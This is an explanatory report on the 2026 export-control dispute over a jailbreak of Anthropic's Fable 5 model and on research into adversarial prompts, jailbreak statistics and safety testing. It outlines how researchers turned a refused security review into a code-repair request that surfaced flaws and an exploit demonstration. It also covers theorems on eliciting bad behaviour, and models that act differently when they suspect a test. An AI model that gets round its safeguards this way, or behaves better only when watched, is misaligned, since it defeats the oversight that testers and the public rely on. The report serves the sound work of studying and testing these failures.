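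According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and one specialist told the reporters that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because people use Claude through remote access, which the export regulations don't control. This legal question doesn't affect whether the safeguard failed.

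### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon has not published the report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She founded Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Planting flaws is a sensible precaution, since a model may remember published ones from its training.

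Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It then complied with the researchers' ordinary request to repair the code, which required finding the flaws. The researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output described differently, because a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how close the code was to a usable attack.

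### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and used to be the administration's AI czar, set out the government's case in a post on 13 June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the bypass. He argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

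Anthropic accepts much of the premise, saying that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 runs on the same model, a hole in its safeguards could matter more than one in a weaker model's. Officials also had to act before anyone knew how far the technique would reach, and a later repair couldn't undo an attack. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

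Sacks gave a secondhand account, which he presented as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the procedure didn't require them to.

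Relations between the company and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute played any part. President Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to view Anthropic as a national security threat in the week of the order. That view could reflect alarm at the report, the older dispute or both.

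### What weaker models could do

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also disputed that Fable had a unique advantage. Moussouris, who signed it, says the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what models can do in general, not about Amazon's results.

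The comparison suggests that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker little help. It doesn't show how far the same technique could have gone, because weaker models can find easy flaws too. Suppose Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each find all 20 flaws in some test code. On harder code, Opus might find 2 of 20, and Mythos 5 might find 12. A tester could measure the danger by using the technique on Fable 5 with the harder code and checking whether it found closer to 2 flaws or 12. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither the company nor the administration has published such a test.

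### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris says the request didn't bypass a guardrail, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day. Sacks treats it as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic calls it a minor one that got no further than the safety margin of its filters.

The dispute is over the reference behaviour, meaning what Fable 5 should have done when asked to repair faulty code, so full agreement on the transcripts would not settle it. A consistency test would not settle it either, because reviewing code and repairing it are different tasks. Switching from one to the other changed the meaning of the request, and a model might reasonably refuse one and accept the other.

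Since Anthropic meant its safeguards to block this behaviour, getting past them was a jailbreak, however ordinary the request. Moussouris's objection is better understood as a criticism of what Anthropic chose to block. The request was also an adversarial prompt when Amazon's researchers sent it, because they were testing the refusal. A programmer who sends the same request to fix her own software isn't attacking anything, but a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish her from the researchers.

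### The repair and its price

The filter can't tell them apart, which helps explain why the new classifier blocks more harmless coding work. Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report and is of little use for judging other ways of reaching the same ability. The company hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier now blocks.

When the classifier blocks a request, the product sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the flaws in Amazon's test. The fix therefore prevents such requests from using Fable 5's extra ability, but users may still be able to find those flaws. This fix makes most sense if the danger was what the technique might have done on harder code, which is closer to the administration's worry than to Anthropic's description of the finding.

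Before the repair, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says the repair did weaken it, and that this hurts organisations that will never qualify for access to Mythos. Anthropic's admission about false alarms supports her claim of harm to defenders, but doesn't show how large the harm is. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, takes a more favourable view in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, writing that the new guardrails, which Amazon's red team helped improve, preserve much stronger reasoning in most areas without giving adversaries significant new abilities. She doesn't describe the original report.

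The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could choose who received it. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

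Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had removed a real danger or because they had decided the danger was smaller than they first thought, so the decision doesn't show who was right. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

### Claims that rest on one party

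The administration and Anthropic dispute whether the company had a fair chance to act, but not the dates or the fact that it kept Fable 5 running until the order arrived. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

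Both accounts may be true. The new classifier wasn't ready until the end of the month, so a choice that Friday between fixing the model and withdrawing it would in practice have meant withdrawing it temporarily. Anthropic could have done that, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said that pausing access would have prevented the order. It is harder to say whether a company should withdraw a product used by so many people because of an unexplained warning.

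Several other claims have only one side, or one anonymous source, behind them.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The government approved Fable 5's release | A person close to Anthropic, to Reuters; a source told Axios only that the government did not object |
| At least five other companies also called officials | Axios, which doesn't name them |
| Officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos | An unnamed source, to Semafor; Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this when discussing the jailbreak |
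| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| Government testers consider the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing the testers' view |

Amazon's report, the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, and the detailed results of Anthropic's comparison with weaker models are not public. Amazon's report is the most important of these because it would show exactly what Fable 5 wrote and how much work the researchers did themselves. The evaluation would show whether officials had evidence beyond that report.

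### Who should hear of a finding

Security researchers have an established way to handle flaws in ordinary software. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, waits, usually for a few months, while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. During the wait, the finder can warn other affected parties. Since 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has passed on such reports and arranged the timing.

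There is no equivalent system for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2026, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report them. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports only from people they have admitted to a programme, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosure without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem.

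Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique quickly, which gives their reply some support but doesn't show that the block would generalise.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a more permissive programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model through the service HackerOne. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Participants are not paid. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

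Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. Testers could then describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could warn governments and other developers at any time. In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse that grades each finding by a published standard and alerts the affected developers and government bodies at the same time, with a limited embargo to allow a repair. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but a neutral grader is clearly needed when the company that receives a report also decides how serious it is.

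Simultaneous notice might have spared Amazon, Anthropic and the White House some of the confusion of 11 and 12 June. The government could still have acted at once if it thought the danger was great enough. An embargo restricts publication, and nobody had published Amazon's technique when Lutnick issued his order.

Testers have little protection. Trying to obtain harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many companies also exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that give security researchers legal assurances, so those assurances may not apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to adopt four measures now, but none is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. Amazon could telephone the White House about its finding, but an independent researcher might lose an account for reporting the same one. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July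 2026, sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers still don't have to respond.

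## What adversarial tests can and cannot prove

Whether a fix such as Fable 5's new classifier will work against new wordings depends partly on why adversarial prompts succeed. Researchers have proposed several causes, and one with good experimental support comes from research on images.

### Patterns that predict the answer but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that adversarial images exploit patterns that help a network label pictures correctly but that people can't see. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses anything that predicts the label, whether the shape of an ear or a faint texture.

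"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that gives each picture *x* a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Suppose this average is 0.8 for ear shape and 0.3 for texture, and the adversary can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust, because the adversary can push the average for texture to −0.2, where texture on average indicates the wrong label.

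To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new label for each photograph at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network gave that label, and relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every photograph in a class the same new label, as if every dog became a cat. A network that learned visible shapes from this set would call real dogs cats. The network trained on this set still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds for real pictures.

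This would explain why changes computed for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues found, because networks that learn from similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nakkiran built adversarial images that don't use such patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with one another.

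The patterns may also be less alien to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) nevertheless argues that human and machine decisions differ fundamentally, because an adversary can often reduce even a superhuman classifier to random guessing.

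Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation of the kiwi errors has the same form, since remarks like the one that misled the models usually do signal a subtraction in school problems. Yang and colleagues' success in training on distractors fits this account, since such training makes these remarks less predictive. But the relabelling experiment used only images, so its result may not hold for text.

### Why refusals fail

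*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation (safety training that is too narrow). Both also appear in NIST's terminology. The objectives compete partly because developers also penalise a model for refusing harmless instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

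Unfamiliar text may play a part in both jailbreaks and misspelt sums. But a jailbreak works only if the model still interprets the request correctly, whereas the model probably gets a misspelt sum wrong because it partly misinterprets the question. Competing objectives can't explain the error on the misspelt sum, but they may help explain why R1 gave the suggested answer of 175 to the geometry problem, since agreeing with the user conflicted with answering correctly.

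Each theory makes predictions that a developer with access to the training process could check.

| Proposed cause | What should reduce the failures | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but predictive features | Training data in which the pattern no longer predicts the answer | The errors persist after such training |
| Competing objectives | A different balance between helpfulness and refusal | Changing the balance makes no difference |
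| Narrow safety training | Safety training on unfamiliar kinds of text | Refusals fail just as often in familiar wording |

A useful experiment would apply the same edits to arithmetic problems and to requests that the model should refuse, and check separately whether the model understood each edited request. If refusals fail only when understanding fails, one cause may explain both kinds of failure. If the model understands a request and complies anyway, the problem lies in the safety training. The evidence so far favours more than one cause, and fixing one kind of failure may not fix the other.

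### A proof that some prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue mathematically in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that training can't remove jailbreaks entirely. Their theorem is narrower than the common summary of it, which is that some prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has any chance of showing.

It treats the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

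P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α may be tiny. When the model receives a prompt *s*, the odds in favour of the bad part become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

so text that is more typical of the bad part gives that part more influence over the response. Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence of the prompt is 150 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After four sentences, the odds are still about 2 to 1 against the bad part. After five, they are about 76 to 1 in its favour.

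In general, Wolf and colleagues guarantee a prompt of no more than

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. Here β is the least that each sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*), and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also lengthens the required prompt, and in a conversation the model's own refusals do too.

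The researchers tried this on a safety-trained, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using disagreeableness as the bad behaviour. Prompts built the way the proof suggests changed the model's behaviour after about three sentences, and a system prompt delayed the change by about one more sentence. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable instead. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that a model divides into two such parts.

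The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The bad part must have a fixed share of all texts, however long, stay bad whatever the prompt, and remain distinguishable from the good part with every further sentence. Many rare failures don't meet these conditions. Suppose a model inserts a rude remark at random once in 1,000 sentences, regardless of what came before. No prompt can make rudeness more likely, even though it has some probability. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no fixed share of long texts that are rude throughout.

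Even where the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that an attacker can find the prompt. It guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, not that the model will produce a long set of accurate instructions. It also assumes a network with fixed weights and no filters, so it doesn't apply to a product that checks its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but it is weak evidence about how easily someone could jailbreak a particular product.

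They also estimate that β was about five times as large in the model with safety training as in the version without it. Safety training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but easier to bring out once a prompt starts in that direction, though they leave this as an open conjecture.

### What a clean record shows

If a tester sends a model 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. This is because the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, where *p* is the true failure rate, and that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

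This limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. A thousand school arithmetic prompts answered without error put no limit on the error rate for legal questions, or even for school arithmetic typed on a phone.

A failure rate below the limit can still matter. If a failure has a 0.01% chance of occurring on each attempt, a test of 1,000 independent attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. A test of 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding it at least once, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A product that receives a million such requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

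Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request affects the chance of a harmful response. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using a jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful response when the model always chose its most probable token, and the share that produced at least one in 10,000 random samples.

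| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a small grader error can greatly inflate the failure rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even for a perfectly safe model. But even if false alarms explained all of Olmo's 17.9% failure rate, the grader would be wrongly flagging only about one harmless response in 50,000. If it errs no more often on the other models, false alarms can't explain Llama 3.1 8B's 74%.

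### Attackers who adapt

Neither the 0.3% limit nor the 63% chance applies to an attacker who learns from each response, because both calculations assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose ten prompts out of a million always make a model fail. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including one of them. An attacker who keeps every edit that brings the model closer to failing, as a worst-case search does, may find one much sooner, and can then reuse it to make the model fail every time.

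A test can find no successful prompts even when many exist. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations drawn from a pool of more than 100 million. Even with a perfect grader, the true rate could still be just under 0.3%, which would mean nearly 300,000 working combinations in that pool.

An attacker may not need much skill to find a wording that is more likely to produce a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Qwen2.5 7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but does not explain all of a roughly 2,000-fold increase. Someone who tested only the original wording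 would have thought the model almost never responded harmfully to that request.

Search can find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, or miss a common one because it tries the wrong prompts. Finding no failures in 1,000 search attempts doesn't justify the 0.3% limit, because the attempts aren't drawn at random.

### Forecasting rare failures

A company can't test as many prompts as its users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict the worst cases in a large set of prompts from a small sample. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt may have a *p* of 1% even if the behaviour doesn't appear the first time it is tested, so the researchers can measure *p* before they see any failure.

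They then look at how the highest values of *p* grow as the number of prompts, *n*, increases. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the score −ln(−ln *p*) of the riskiest prompts will often rise in a straight line with ln *n*. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a *p* of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1%. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, every further tenfold increase in *n* reduces −ln *p* by a third of its remaining value. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would work 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

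To check the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 prompts on each of several dangerous subjects. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest *p* among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. So some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, although in many of these cases both the predicted and true probabilities were tiny. In a safety test, forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

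Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller check on whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the prompts weren't attacks.

The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample, far fewer than the billions a popular product receives. The line depends on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can shift it a lot. The method also assumes that the sample and later prompts come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts as real messages arrive, which would help with gradual changes in how people use a product but less with a newly discovered jailbreak.

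Angell and colleagues later tested a related forecast, using 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and reported a close match. This forecast was much easier, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and contained rewordings of many of the same requests.

Their more useful contribution is a way to measure *p* with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample responses from the altered version, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the altered version once in ten. Then 500 samples from the altered version contain about 50 harmful responses. If each has a weight of about 1/1,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives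 an estimate of 0.01%. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests using such direct estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, though its own experiments concern single tokens.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method for estimating how rare a failure is from a model's responses alone. It calculates the probability in stages. Suppose 10% of random prompts produce responses over some length, 10% of the prompts in that group pass a higher threshold, and 20% of those pass the final one. The probability that a random prompt passes the final threshold is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. An ordinary search for failures doesn't keep track of how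 rare they are. The researchers used RareTrap to estimate the chance of excessively long responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

The random prompts come from a mathematical rule that picks tokens from another model's vocabulary, so they don't represent what users type. Replacing that model changed the probabilities substantially. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often failures happen in use.

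### Harder to define than a wrong label

All these calculations need a clear definition of failure. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image researcher can limit each pixel's change to 8 steps out of 255 and count the wrong labels. This limit was always artificial, but it let everyone compare attacks and defences on the same problem, which researchers still haven't solved after a decade of work. Jailbreaks have no formal definition of harm and no natural limit on the prompt. Automated search also works less well on text, and Rando and colleagues say the strongest attacks still come from people.

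Rando and colleagues also give three arguments against their position. Image researchers may have been solving a toy problem, while jailbreak researchers are tackling the real one. Preventing a jailbreak may also be simpler than labelling images, because some outputs should never appear. Finally, newer models seem harder to attack, but they reply that this is progress on average cases, with little improvement in the worst case.

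The paper's title claims more than this argument supports. Using a fixed set of attacks, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two models and none in two others, which is a meaningful difference even without a formal definition of harm. But an adaptive program still got some harmful responses from Fable 5, so the distinction between average and worst cases still holds.

The criticism applies much less to tests that try to elicit wrong answers. The pencils question has one right answer, and a tester can state exactly which letters may change. Rando and colleagues recommend formal problems of this kind for scientific work but accept less precise demonstrations when the aim is to expose an immediate danger.

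### Errors that more trials don't remove

A larger sample reduces chance variation but not a grader's bias. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of successful attempts. If such misses are random, zero recorded failures in 1,000 trials puts the true rate below about 0.39%, rather than the 0.3% that would apply if the grader missed nothing. The problem is worse when the grader and the safeguard miss the same harmful responses. Rando and colleagues point out that a filter resembling the grader can get a nearly perfect score. It removes the responses that the grader would have flagged, and the harmful responses that both miss count as safe.

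Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, and it may contain many near-copies of the same text, so outsiders often can't confirm that a question is new to the model. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test's questions and gets 70% right when it hasn't memorised the answers. It scores 76% on the original wording, but only 70% if rewording stops it from recognising the memorised questions. The 6-point drop comes from memorisation, though a tester might mistake it for brittleness, and 70% is the better estimate of the model's ability.

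Repairs fitted to known attacks create a similar problem. Rando and colleagues note that several defences were less robust than their first evaluations suggested. Companies also update their products without announcing it, so when an attack stops working, an outsider may not know whether the developer strengthened the whole safeguard or only blocked that prompt. Private test items help only until the developer has seen enough of them to train on.

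### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose it takes a harmful action in 2% of situations that it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published work in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information from users. These actions became much rarer in their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

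Recognising a test matters most when a model has to make a choice, such as whether to refuse a request or report a problem. It doesn't give the model the answer to an arithmetic problem, though it might lead the model to check its work more carefully. A tester can look for the effect by running an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same case. A difference in behaviour suggests that the model responds to the setting, although the realistic version may also be harder for other reasons. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

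The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, which is partly why Anthropic added a filter to *Petri 2.0*. Eshra and colleagues describe another approach, an OpenAI method that estimates how often a model misbehaves by sampling conversations that resemble real use. Its estimates are less precise when the misbehaviour is very rare. Testers can make rare misbehaviour appear more often by using contrived situations, but the model may recognise that they are contrived.
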